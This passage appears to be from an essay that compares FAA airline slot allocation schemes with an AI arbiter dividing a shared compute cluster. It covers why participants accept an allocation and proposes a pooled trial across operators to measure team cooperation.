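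All airlines comply with ground delay programs even though none can leave one, so the option to leave can't be essential to compliance. It may matter more for acceptance, because when principals could leave but stay, that is some evidence that they accept the allocation. An AI arbiter whose principals can leave should look at which ones do. If the small teams drop out of a shared cluster and the large ones stay, average satisfaction among the remaining users may rise even as the arrangement gets worse for the small teams it was failing.

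The second condition best separates CDM from the auctions. CDM offered nearly every airline something, while the auctions would have taken slots from the seven biggest holders. A plausible explanation is that airlines accept allocations that benefit them, and that war games, reasons and appeals make little difference. Incumbents' opposition in 2008, even to a plan that would have paid them the proceeds, supports this explanation.

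The FAA's three cases can't settle the matter, because six conditions, each either met or not, allow 64 combinations. The cases also differ in other ways. CDM rations landing times that expire within hours, while the auctions concerned slots that airlines had treated as their own for decades and built terminals around. The FAA's legal authority was clear for CDM and disputed for the auctions. SMART has been running for less than three months and has not yet made anyone wait.

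A cluster operator could learn more by changing one condition at a time. Half of the research teams might control the order of jobs within their own share, while the arbiter ordered the other half's jobs by the same published rule. The operator would then count how many teams do something that takes a little effort and brings them no reward, such as telling the arbiter early that they won't need a reservation. If 60% of teams did so without control and 70% with it, the operator would need about 350 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few clusters have that many teams, so several operators would have to run the same trial and pool their results. They would also have to include teams that usually lose, because the teams that usually win will accept almost any rule.
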